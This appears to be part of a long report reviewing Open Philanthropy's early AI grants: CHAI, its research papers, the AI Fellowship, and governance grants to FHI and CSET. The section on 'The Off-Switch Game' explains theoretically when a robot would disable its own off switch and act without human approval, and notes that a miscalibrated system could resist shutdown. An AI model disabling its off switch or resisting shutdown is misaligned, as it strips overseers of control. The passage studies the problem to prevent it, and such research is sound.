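Open Philanthropy was experimenting with attaching numerical predictions to its grants so that it could check its judgement later. For CHAI, it recorded a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the relevant technical advisors would also consider its reputation in the field reasonably good. If these two conditions were unrelated and each was 70% likely, for example, the chance of meeting both would be 49%.

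The spending half seems to have failed. CHAI spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and reached $2 million only in 2019. These figures may leave out BERI's spending on the centre's behalf, but adding the whole 2017 BERI grant would still bring the 2018 figure to only $1.85 million. The target was always going to be hard to reach with the launch grant alone, because CHAI needed about another $900,000 a year and Open Philanthropy had been unable to identify a likely funder.

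The half about reputation probably came true. In donor suggestions that Open Philanthropy published in 2017, Dewey noted that NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted a CHAI paper called "Inverse Reward Design" for an oral presentation. He knew of no AI safety paper that mainstream researchers had received better. "Inverse Reward Design" describes a robot that treats the reward its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wants. This evidence is reliable mainly in the situations the designer had in mind, so the robot becomes cautious in unfamiliar ones. CHAI's researchers also reported that many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI mentioned safety as a possible focus. Dewey was not one of the technical advisors, but at least one of them very likely agreed with him.

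The forecast as a whole was therefore most likely wrong, by about a year and half a million dollars. One wrong forecast is almost no evidence of whether a 50% estimate was reasonable. Open Philanthropy has since explained that the person who made a prediction typically scores it too, and that person could interpret a phrase like "reasonably good reputation" generously.

#### Growth after the launch

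The centre grew into something like what Open Philanthropy had described. *2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists nine faculty investigators, roughly 25 doctoral students and a staff of five. Attendance at CHAI's annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when the workshop moved online because of the pandemic. A little over half of the 2020 participants said that the workshop had led them to significantly change their work.

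Russell also listed former students who had gone on to Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Field-building grants are meant to produce results like these, although this grant wasn't responsible for all of them. Jaime Fisac, who went to Princeton, first became interested through a course that Russell taught in spring 2016, before the centre existed. Dorsa Sadigh, who went to Stanford, came to CHAI from another Berkeley lab and finished her doctorate in 2017. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a better example of the grant's effect, since he worked on CHAI's central ideas from the beginning. As far as Russell knew, he was also the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI.

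Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* recommends the centre to donors, but it is less independent than it looks, because it relies on the research and judgement of Open Philanthropy's staff, including Dewey, and discloses that Open Philanthropy has funded Founders Pledge. Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied with the centre, since it renewed the launch grant in 2021. It now lists the renewal as $11,955,246 over five years, more than double the launch grant's yearly rate.

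### Theory and experiments under one label

Calling these grants institution-building describes what Open Philanthropy set up, but not what the people there did all day, which was mainly research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the centre might study:

- How a system can learn human values from several sources, such as text and video.
- How to define goals that involve things a system can only partly observe or its designers can only partly define, such as "health" and "death".
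- How human values are structured, given that people are inconsistent and have limited powers of reasoning.
- Conceptual questions, such as what an ideal set of values would look like, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over time.

Work on the first topic would usually be empirical, and work on the last is mostly philosophy and mathematics. The other two could be studied in either way, depending on who worked on them.

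#### Teaching a robot what to make

CHAI's best-known early idea came from a paper that combined theory and experiment, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016). The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. The technique normally assumes that the person is doing the task as well as possible. The paper instead describes the situation as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

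In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 51 cents to the human and a staple 49 cents. The robot knows that the two values add up to a dollar, but begins by treating every split as equally likely.

A human who ignores the robot will make two paperclips, worth $1.02. The robot infers that paperclips are worth more than staples, between 50 cents and a dollar each, and makes 90 of them, worth $45.90. If the human instead makes one of each, worth $1.00, a robot that expects to be taught will infer that the values are close. It will then make 50 of each, worth $50, so the human gives up 2 cents and gains $4.10 from the robot's production.

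The paper proves that demonstrating a task as an expert would do it alone is not always the best way to teach a robot. It also shows that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to a known type of planning problem, which is still hard but much easier than the general problem for two players with private information. In a simulation, a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. After an expert demonstration, the robot had learned where the highest reward was and little else. It learned the rewards across the whole grid more accurately from a demonstration designed to teach.

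This paper appeared in June 2016, two months before the grant, so Open Philanthropy was funding more work of this kind, not the original idea. A follow-up, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), had the same mixture. It derived a mathematical shortcut that made the planning problem exponentially easier, then applied it to larger problems. In the resulting solutions, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

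#### The off-switch game

The same four Berkeley researchers acknowledged support from both CHAI and Open Philanthropy for their next paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which was much closer to pure theory. *The Off-Switch Game* examines when a robot that can disable its own off switch would choose to leave it working. MIRI's researchers had studied the same problem, but had managed at best a robot that was indifferent to whether its switch worked. The Berkeley group wanted one that would prefer to keep it working.

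Their solution was to make the robot unsure what the human wants. For example, a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of costing the human 5. It has three options:

- It can bypass the human and act, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A human who knows the true value will allow the action if it is good and press the switch if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

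The robot does best by waiting, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. The paper proves that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

Real people make mistakes, though. If the human chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.6, so the robot does better by disabling the switch and acting. If the robot is certain that the action is good, any chance of human error makes disabling the switch the better choice. This is not always a flaw, and the researchers pointed out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

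A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want isn't much use to them. Russell also acknowledged that a system with the wrong starting assumptions could become certain that it knew people's preferences, and then resist being switched off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a human who communicates preferences to the robot. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

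The off-switch paper contains theorems and plots of their consequences but no experiments with learning systems, so on its own it would count as theoretical research. Some of CHAI's other work was even closer to MIRI's. Andrew Critch began a proof at MIRI that two programs with limited computing power can cooperate by examining each other, and he took it through peer review at CHAI. The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem, which had been an obstacle to MIRI's work on self-trusting programs. Other CHAI researchers attacked game-playing systems that had seemed robust, and tested their models of human behaviour on real people.

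Open Philanthropy did not divide the launch grant between theory and experiments, and several of the papers would also be hard to divide that way. Classification affects the total for theory most, since counting all five grants as theory would roughly double it.

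## Training researchers: the AI Fellowship and smaller awards

The launch grant for CHAI created a place where students could work on AI safety. In 2018 Open Philanthropy began paying students directly, wherever they were studying, through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. It committed about $3.57 million to 15 doctoral students in 2018 and 2019, or 3% of the $117 million. Two smaller awards, totaling $309,000, paid for scholarships and for programmers to change careers.

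### How the fellowship worked

Full-time doctoral students in AI or machine learning could apply from any country and at any stage, even before they had started. Each year through the fifth year of the doctorate, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs, and tuition and fees. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists these amounts for applications due in October 2019, a few months after Open Philanthropy chose its second class. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) lists the same amounts for a later round, so the first two classes probably had similar terms.

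Applicants sent a CV, letters of recommendation and a two-page statement about their research. Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, a guide for applicants to one of the last rounds, says programme staff and outside machine learning researchers read the statements. Staff thought they could learn more from a student's motivations and reasoning than from the immediate research plan. An applicant could therefore propose work that seemed directly useful or show careful thinking about how their research related to the risks of AI.

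The statement was not binding. Fellows could change topic, take the money to another university or defer it during an internship, and Open Philanthropy made no claim on their results. Open Philanthropy planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year to discuss their work and meet other researchers with similar interests.

### The two classes

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) announced seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, at a cost of about $1,245,000. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) announced eight from more than 175, at about $2,325,000. Across the two years, roughly one applicant in 24 succeeded. Both times, Open Philanthropy said it had looked for applicants with academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research.

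The 2018 class cost about $178,000 per fellow and the 2019 class about $291,000. Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference, but stage of study and tuition could account for it. Support was $50,000 a year before tuition and ended with the fifth year, so a student about to start could receive $250,000, and a student finishing the second year only $150,000. The 2018 total would cover about three and a half years per fellow even if none of it went to tuition, so some of that class must have been well into their doctorates.

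Tuition probably also mattered a lot. Three of the seven 2018 fellows were at Oxford or in Zurich, while seven of the eight 2019 fellows were at American universities, which often charge more. Only one of the 2019 fellows had yet to start, so the eight could receive at most 31 years of support in total under the later terms. Stipends and research money for 31 years come to $1.55 million, which leaves at least $775,000 for tuition and fees, or $25,000 per year of study.

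#### What the fellows worked on

The table sorts the fellows by the research interests Open Philanthropy listed when it chose them. Work that combines proofs with training or testing a system counts as empirical, as with the Stanford certificates.

| Fellow | Class | University | Research at selection | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Stanford | Provably reliable and fair machine learning | Empirical |
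| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Oxford | Inference and optimisation tools for large models | Empirical |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | ETH Zurich | Robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings | Empirical |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | MIT | Models of how people learn and understand language | Other |
| Michael Janner | 2018 | Berkeley | Flexible problem-solving in machines | Empirical |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | Strategy in games with hidden information | Empirical |
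| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Oxford | Explaining the inside of neural networks | Empirical |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Oxford | Scaling networks towards trillions of parameters | Empirical |
| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | MIT | Robust and reliable learning systems | Empirical |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | MIT | Provable methods for robustness, privacy and fairness | Empirical |
| Lydia T. Liu | 2019 | Berkeley | Theoretical foundations of reliable machine learning | Theoretical |
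| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | Berkeley | Learning problems that unfold over time | Theoretical |
| Pratyusha Kalluri | 2019 | Stanford | Interpretability and conceptual reasoning in models | Empirical |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2019 | Stanford | Language-using agents that work safely with people | Empirical |
| Smitha Milli | 2019 | Berkeley | Learning what people want despite their irrationality | Empirical |

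Twelve of the fifteen fellows are classed here as empirical, two as theoretical and one, a cognitive scientist, as neither. A few of these are judgement calls. Simchowitz is under theory because researchers usually study his kind of problem mathematically, although Open Philanthropy's short description doesn't make clear whether he did. Moving Raghunathan, Berkenkamp and Adebayo, who all wanted provable guarantees, to theory would still leave nine empirical fellows and five theoretical ones. All of the theoretical work is about systems that learn from data, unlike MIRI's work on ideal reasoners.

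The fellowship was therefore mostly support for empirical machine learning, but a good part of that research had no obvious connection to safety. Open Philanthropy later suggested three broad areas to applicants, namely reward learning, reliability and interpretability (inspecting and understanding how a trained model works). The research of nine of the fifteen fellows fit one of these areas, three from 2018 and six from 2019. Among the others, Brown had built the first AI system to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and Gomez planned to build much larger networks, which would, if anything, make AI more capable.

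Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants, told a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum that the fellows were mostly not early-career "AI safety" researchers. The commenter replied that the justification for funding them must then be quite different, and it was. Open Philanthropy was betting that capable students who took the long-term effects of AI seriously would find useful work to do, whatever they were working on when they applied.

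Under the main rule, the whole fellowship counts as institution-building because the money paid for training and was not tied to a research topic. Dividing each class's total equally among its fellows and sorting by their topics would put about $2.8 million in empirical research and $0.6 million in theory.

### Later classes

Open Philanthropy chose three more classes. In 2020 it awarded about $2.3 million to ten students, chosen from more than 380 applicants. For 2021 it had 397 applicants. Good Ventures first listed five fellows and $1.3 million for that class, which Open Philanthropy later reduced to four fellows and $1 million. The last class, in 2022, had eleven fellows and cost Open Philanthropy about $1.84 million. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of those fellows.

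The 2020 class included Dami Choi, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto whom Maddison, an earlier fellow, was co-supervising. The fellowship deserves little credit for Maddison's career, since he had already won a best paper award at a leading conference and helped to found the AlphaGo project. Brown and Liu had also won major awards before they were chosen. For students this successful, the fellowship was more likely to change what they worked on than whether they became researchers.

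The programme became narrower over time. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) invited students interested in "any research topic within AI". The later guide for applicants instead asked for research that would make a global catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. Seven of the eleven descriptions of fellows in 2022 mention aligning AI systems with people's values, preferences or reasoning, or AI alignment as a field, compared with one of the fifteen in 2018 and 2019. Part of this may be a change in vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute's involvement probably also contributed, since its *PhD Fellows* describes a programme specifically for research on "AI existential safety".

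Open Philanthropy then paused the fellowship "until further notice", without giving a reason in the guide. A shortage of staff may have contributed. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, said in a forum comment that it had lacked the staff for this kind of grantmaking for a year or two, though he did not mention the fellowship.

No direct replacement followed. The closest thing for technical researchers was a public call for proposals in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the call, describes 21 research areas and marks the ones that staff were most eager to fund. Applicants had to start from that list, whereas students in 2018 could win a fellowship without a safety project. The Future of Life Institute's programme continued for several more years, but according to the institute's *Fellowships*, it also took no applications in the autumn of 2026.

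### Scholarships, retraining and other small awards

In 2018 Open Philanthropy also gave two AI researchers scholarships worth a total of about $159,000 over two years, to cover tuition, living expenses and travel during their degrees. That averages about $40,000 a year each, less than a fellow's stipend and research money. Open Philanthropy described the scholarships as part of an effort to expand technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified" people early in their careers.

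MIRI received $150,000 to offer stipends and guidance to programmers and other technically skilled people who were considering a move into work on AI risk. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected each person's transition to take three to six months and thought the stipends would make it easier for "aligned individuals" to leave their jobs. Unlike the fellowship, which mostly took people already doing research, this grant was meant to bring in people from outside research.

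Open Philanthropy also made small grants for workshops and for the Distill prize, an award for explaining machine learning clearly. These all count as institution-building and are too small to affect the overall split.

### Who gets to be an AI safety researcher

Paying people to enter a field gives a funder some control over who belongs to it. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how this happens in AI safety by studying online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. It argues that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (roughly, giving great weight to the far future) have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

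Ahmed and her colleagues argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the online forums, takes a job building language models and reads the community's papers in her spare time. The ideas that brought her in also influence what she considers a good research question. As people like her spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, their views begin to look like expert consensus.

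The main example in the paper's introduction is a different funder, the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used the fund's money to take a semester off teaching, and had thought of it as just another grant without looking into the ideas behind it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the paper, said that effective altruist and longtermist money created a funnel that pulled scientists towards one ideology and hid other paths.

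Some of this applies to Open Philanthropy's fellowship. Applicants had to show an interest in AI's long-term effects, so a student who considered that subject a distraction from present harms had little chance. The fellows met regularly, and some had links to groups that Open Philanthropy already funded. By 2022, at least four of the eleven had worked or interned at CHAI or had Russell as an adviser. These links are consistent with both a successful pipeline and a closed community.

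The classes of 2018 and 2019 were much less uniform than the criticism implies. Eleven of the fifteen fellows had a named adviser, and only two of those advisers, Liang and Dragan, were professors with grants from Open Philanthropy. At least four fellows described fairness, equity or the effects of AI on society as part of their work. Ahmed and her colleagues associate present-day harms with a separate "AI ethics" community, which people often portray as the opponent of AI safety, but Open Philanthropy was paying students whose interests covered both.

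The fellows also stayed in ordinary university departments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built a separate intellectual world, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. The fellowship worked against this separation, since advisers and reviewers with no stake in AI safety would judge much of the research.

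This reply is weaker for the later classes and weakest for the small awards, where Open Philanthropy and MIRI openly wanted people who shared their values. That could be a problem even for someone who cares mostly about catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a research community that limits AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems will probably be less effective at reducing the harm AI does, and may help companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. But a funder with a few hundred thousand dollars for an unpopular problem has some reason to choose people who already want to work on it.

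*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed's concerns about a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers, whoever funds them, share their materials publicly and document their claims well enough for outsiders to challenge them. Doctoral students already do some of this because, unlike MIRI's researchers, they have to publish.

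## Strategy: policy, forecasting and governance grants

From 2016 to 2018 Open Philanthropy made nine mostly small grants, worth about $5.3 million altogether, for research and advice on questions such as what governments should do about AI and how long they had to prepare. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. This was more than ten times as much as the other nine grants combined, and almost half of the money in the record.

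### The small grants

The fullest explanation of these grants is *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written in late 2020 by Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the Wilson Center and Georgetown grants for Open Philanthropy. He used "AI governance" to mean the norms, laws, policies and institutions, in companies as well as governments, that will affect how AI turns out for society. The post came with a list of every grant Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for AI governance. The last column of the table gives Muehlhauser's guesses of how much of each grant paid for governance work.

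| Date | Recipient | Amount | Subject | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | George Mason University (Robin Hanson) | $277,435 | A future in which no single group controls AI | Over 90% |
| November 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | Preliminary policy questions | 35–90% |
| December 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | Effects of human-level AI | 35–90% |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $1,995,425 | Existential risks, especially from AI | Under 35% |
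| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Governance and policy | Over 90% |
| 2017 | Yale University (Allan Dafoe) | $299,320 | Global politics of AI | Over 90% |
| 2018 | University of Oxford (Allan Dafoe) | $429,770 | Global politics of AI | Over 90% |
| 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | Strategic questions about AI risk | 35–90% |
| 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 | Seminars for policymakers | Over 90% |

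If the guesses are right, governance work received about $2.8 million to $3.9 million of the $5.3 million. Most of the rest is the grant to the Future of Humanity Institute, which also worked on many other topics.

Hanson, an economist, wanted to know what would happen if human-level AI came from the steady accumulation of ordinary software, with no company or government dominating the process. He planned to assume that costs and values would follow the same patterns as in past software, and to work out the social consequences during and after the transition. Open Philanthropy did not think this was necessarily the most likely future, but it hoped the research would lead to a book and give other people a model for analysing different scenarios. It also believed that Hanson would turn to another subject without the money. Its main worry was that advanced AI might be very different from other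 software. That worry looks justified, since developers now train the leading systems as large neural networks instead of assembling them from separately written tools. Hanson's assumption that no company or government would dominate has been more accurate, since several companies in more than one country are building these systems.

Open Philanthropy also funded forecasting through two grants to AI Impacts, a small project that studies the likely effects of human-level AI. Both were for general support, and Open Philanthropy called the second a "discretionary grant", so they probably received less scrutiny than the larger awards.

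Open Philanthropy's grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was an early attempt to find out what AI policy research might look like. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy talked to Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, and a colleague about computer security, international governance and the AI research field. It made the grant six months later. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) names no particular question for the research and justifies the choice of EFF mainly by Eckersley's experience of technology policy and advocacy.

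The grant to UCLA was much larger because it paid for people over several years. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, the law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years to publish academic research on governing advanced AI. The grant also paid for meetings. Helen Toner, then at Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant.

Dafoe, a political scientist, studied how advanced AI might affect relations between countries. Open Philanthropy's grant to Yale paid for two full-time research assistants and part of the cost of his work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The next year's gift went directly to Oxford so that he could continue there.

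The Wilson Center, a nonpartisan policy forum in Washington, ran seminars on AI for congressional staff, executive branch officials and a few members of Congress. Open Philanthropy hoped the seminars would inform decisions and help it find influential experts to support. It renewed and expanded the grant in 2020.

It is hard to say what most of these grants achieved. Muehlhauser gave examples of work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, presumably by a very small amount each. His examples include the Wilson Center seminars but not Hanson, AI Impacts or UCLA. The omissions are only weak evidence that the research had little effect, because he wasn't giving a complete list and some of the grants had ended only recently.

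### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, studied risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant, thought Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis of AI risk anyone had written. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on these questions.

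Most of the grant to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was for its reserves rather than new research. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) says that £1 million of the £1.62 million would raise them from about £327,000 to a little more than one year's spending. FHI was funded mainly by academic grants, which arrived irregularly. Larger reserves would let it offer jobs before hearing whether a grant application had succeeded. The rest of the grant would help pay for new junior staff.

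Beckstead's doubts were mostly about whether more money would produce much more good work. Bostrom had produced a lot of FHI's most influential research, but his position was already funded, and he gave the junior researchers fairly little guidance. FHI was the strongest group in AI strategy, but it was not well placed to advise a government because it had limited experience with policy analysis and limited technical knowledge of machine learning.

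FHI is also hard to classify. It worked with DeepMind on technical AI safety, and the 2017 grant formally included an earlier award to hire a biosecurity researcher, Piers Millett. FHI's staff mainly did strategic analysis, so under the main rule the whole $1,995,425 counts as strategy. By Muehlhauser's guess, at most $700,000 of it would count.

#### The larger grant of 2018

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy promised FHI far more, up to £13,428,434 over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists $12,250,810 as committed, with the remainder depending on whether FHI hired the people it wanted. The committed sum is more than twice the total of the nine grants in the table. But Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks", like its grants to the Future of Life Institute, so it isn't in the AI record.

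The package covered AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", roughly the study of how to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The largest parts paid for an education and training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and in FHI's Governance of AI programme. Good Ventures lists AI among the package's focus areas. Open Philanthropy did not divide the sum by subject, but Muehlhauser guessed that AI governance received less than 35% of it, or at most about $4.3 million. The figure could be higher if macrostrategy is counted as AI strategy.

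Even half of Muehlhauser's maximum would have made this the largest strategy grant before the one to Georgetown. So Open Philanthropy's spending on strategy was already growing in 2018, and the jump to $55 million was a little less sudden than it appears from the AI record.

Two smaller grants also fall outside the record. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $260,000 in August 2017, according to Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security*, and $400,352 in September 2018. Both grants supported Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, in explaining the risks of new technology to the American government. Muehlhauser guessed that over 90% of this work was AI governance, but Open Philanthropy filed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks". The first grant allowed Danzig to produce the report *Technology Roulette*, according to Open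 Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*. The report later became part of the case for CSET.

### Why the early grants were small

Muehlhauser's main difficulty was knowing what to aim for. Open Philanthropy couldn't tell whether achieving many of the possible goals would do good or harm, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". For example, stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might make AI safer, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress in AI might produce economic growth that makes politics more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

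Muehlhauser used an example to show how much the risk of harm matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. Now suppose the chance of doing nothing is 40% and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so each unit costs twice as much, $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt. He had met this problem more often in governance grants than in technical research grants.

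Open Philanthropy therefore paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, and for people who might act on the answers later. It could also give policymakers better information before settling every policy question. Relatively few people working on AI governance were mainly interested in transformative AI. Muehlhauser thought this was understandable, since the subject was speculative and too distant for most governments and companies to plan for. Open Philanthropy would fund people with no interest in transformative AI if it was persuaded that their work would help. Spending varied a lot from year to year, depending partly on staff time and especially on the opportunities staff found.

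But a grant that affected policy at the right moment could be very valuable. Muehlhauser gave an example from the end of the Soviet Union, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger that Soviet nuclear weapons would fall into the wrong hands. Ash Carter, later the American secretary of defense, and his colleagues wrote a report. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation later that year with Carter's help. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

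Muehlhauser picked this case because it was a success, so it is very weak evidence of how often such reports work. He used it only to show how large the effect of technology policy can be. Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based giving", meaning it would accept many failures for a chance at a result of that size.

### The Georgetown grant

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* says the $55 million would cover five years. That is $11 million a year, about twice the total of the nine earlier grants. Georgetown placed CSET in its school of foreign service, which trains many American diplomats and officials. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* named Open Philanthropy as the funder and described CSET's intended readers as academics and policymakers in the United States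 and abroad. Open Philanthropy also listed important news outlets among the intended readers.

CSET planned to begin with AI and security and perhaps move on to other technologies. It would follow technical developments around the world, particularly in countries of interest to American policymakers, and write reports and briefings with practical options. It also aimed to prepare staff and students for important policy jobs.

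The grant is recorded under January 2019, but Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* calls it the largest AI recommendation of 2018. Yearly totals therefore differ greatly depending on which year includes the grant.

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI continued to advance quickly, people would increasingly demand that governments act. Whether government action helped would depend on details nobody could foresee, so officials would need good advice when the time came. This rationale partly avoids the problem of sign uncertainty, since a funder can want officials to be well informed without knowing what they should decide.

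Open Philanthropy did, however, agree with Danzig that people in national security often concentrated too much on having better technology than other countries. Superior technology doesn't prevent accidents or what Danzig called "emergent effects", which come from a whole system and can't be found in any one part of it. For example, two countries might each build a system for responding quickly to an attack. If each fears that the other will strike first, both have a reason to act before they are sure what is happening, even though neither system is faulty. Open Philanthropy thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers much worse.

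#### Why such a large grant was possible

The main reason was Jason Matheny, who would lead CSET. He had been an assistant director of national intelligence and had run IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. He had also worked for many years in global health. Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at low cost and was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. People in defence, intelligence and policy told its staff privately that they respected him. Open Philanthropy believed no one else combined these qualities to the same degree.

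Matheny had also assembled a team capable of using the money. It included a former CIA expert on Chinese science, a former chief judge of the country's highest military appeals court, and Dewey Murdick, a data scientist who had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Toner joined them after leaving Open Philanthropy and studying AI in Beijing. By contrast, Hanson's grant had paid for his time and an assistant.

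*Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) describes CSET in its first year as a group of 30 people. The grant of $11 million a year came to over $360,000 per person, which left room to grow. In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Toner remembered people being surprised that anyone wanted a whole organisation for technology and national security, and asking whether that meant four people.

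Open Philanthropy explained that its grant to CSET was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. Even with the grant, its annual spending on AI risks would be lower than its spending on global health or on scientific research. Open Philanthropy also considered the grant the best opportunity it could expect for some time to fill one of the most important gaps in AI safety. These reasons support a large grant, but, as with OpenAI, Open Philanthropy did not explain how it chose the exact amount.

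#### What could go wrong

Advanced AI was poorly understood in 2019, so Open Philanthropy thought it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice. It also worried that CSET could do harm by drawing attention to AI and encouraging governments to regulate it too soon. It was reassured because it believed Matheny's team was also cautious about this.

The grant depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. In January 2021, while he was still in charge, it gave CSET another $8 million, and that August it added $38,920,000 over three years. That brought its commitments to CSET to about $102 million in less than three years. Matheny later became president of the RAND Corporation. In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million for him to spend at his discretion.

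### Strategy or institution-building?

CSET was both a source of policy research and a new institution. Open Philanthropy said the grant was to "launch" CSET, and later described it as a think tank the grant had "incubated". Those descriptions would also fit the launch grant for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which this report classifies as institution-building. Classifying the CSET grant the same way would move $55 million out of strategy and leave only the nine small grants there.

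There is a reasonable case for treating the Berkeley and CSET grants differently. The Berkeley centre mixed theory and experiments, so neither research category fits its whole grant. CSET's staff mostly worked on policy, and Muehlhauser put the governance share of its grant at over 90%. Open Philanthropy also mainly wanted the grant to improve advice for policymakers, so sorting by purpose favours strategy too. This report therefore counts the CSET grant as strategy, but this choice affects the totals far more than any other except the classification of OpenAI.

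Muehlhauser also estimated that 35% to 90% of the OpenAI grant ($10.5 million to $27 million) supported governance, though he called his figures "just guesses". That range is surprisingly high for a lab whose staff mostly trained AI systems. He may have been thinking of the influence Open Philanthropy hoped to gain from the partnership.

### CSET's early work and influence

By late 2020 CSET was publishing a newsletter on AI policy and had produced detailed research on the supply chain for computer chips. Muehlhauser included both among his examples of helpful work. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American charity, also funded CSET, awarding it $2 million over two years in November 2019 for research on AI and cybersecurity. The foundation's *Georgetown University* lists the risk of accidents in cyber operations among the topics, along with attack and defence.

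The research on chips seems to have had the most effect. A summary of Wiblin's September 2025 interview with Toner describes CSET as influential in the analysis that led to American controls on selling some chip technology to China. Making advanced chips requires specialised equipment from a few companies, so a government that knows where the bottlenecks are can restrict another country's supply. Toner now thinks the strategy behind the controls has become muddled.

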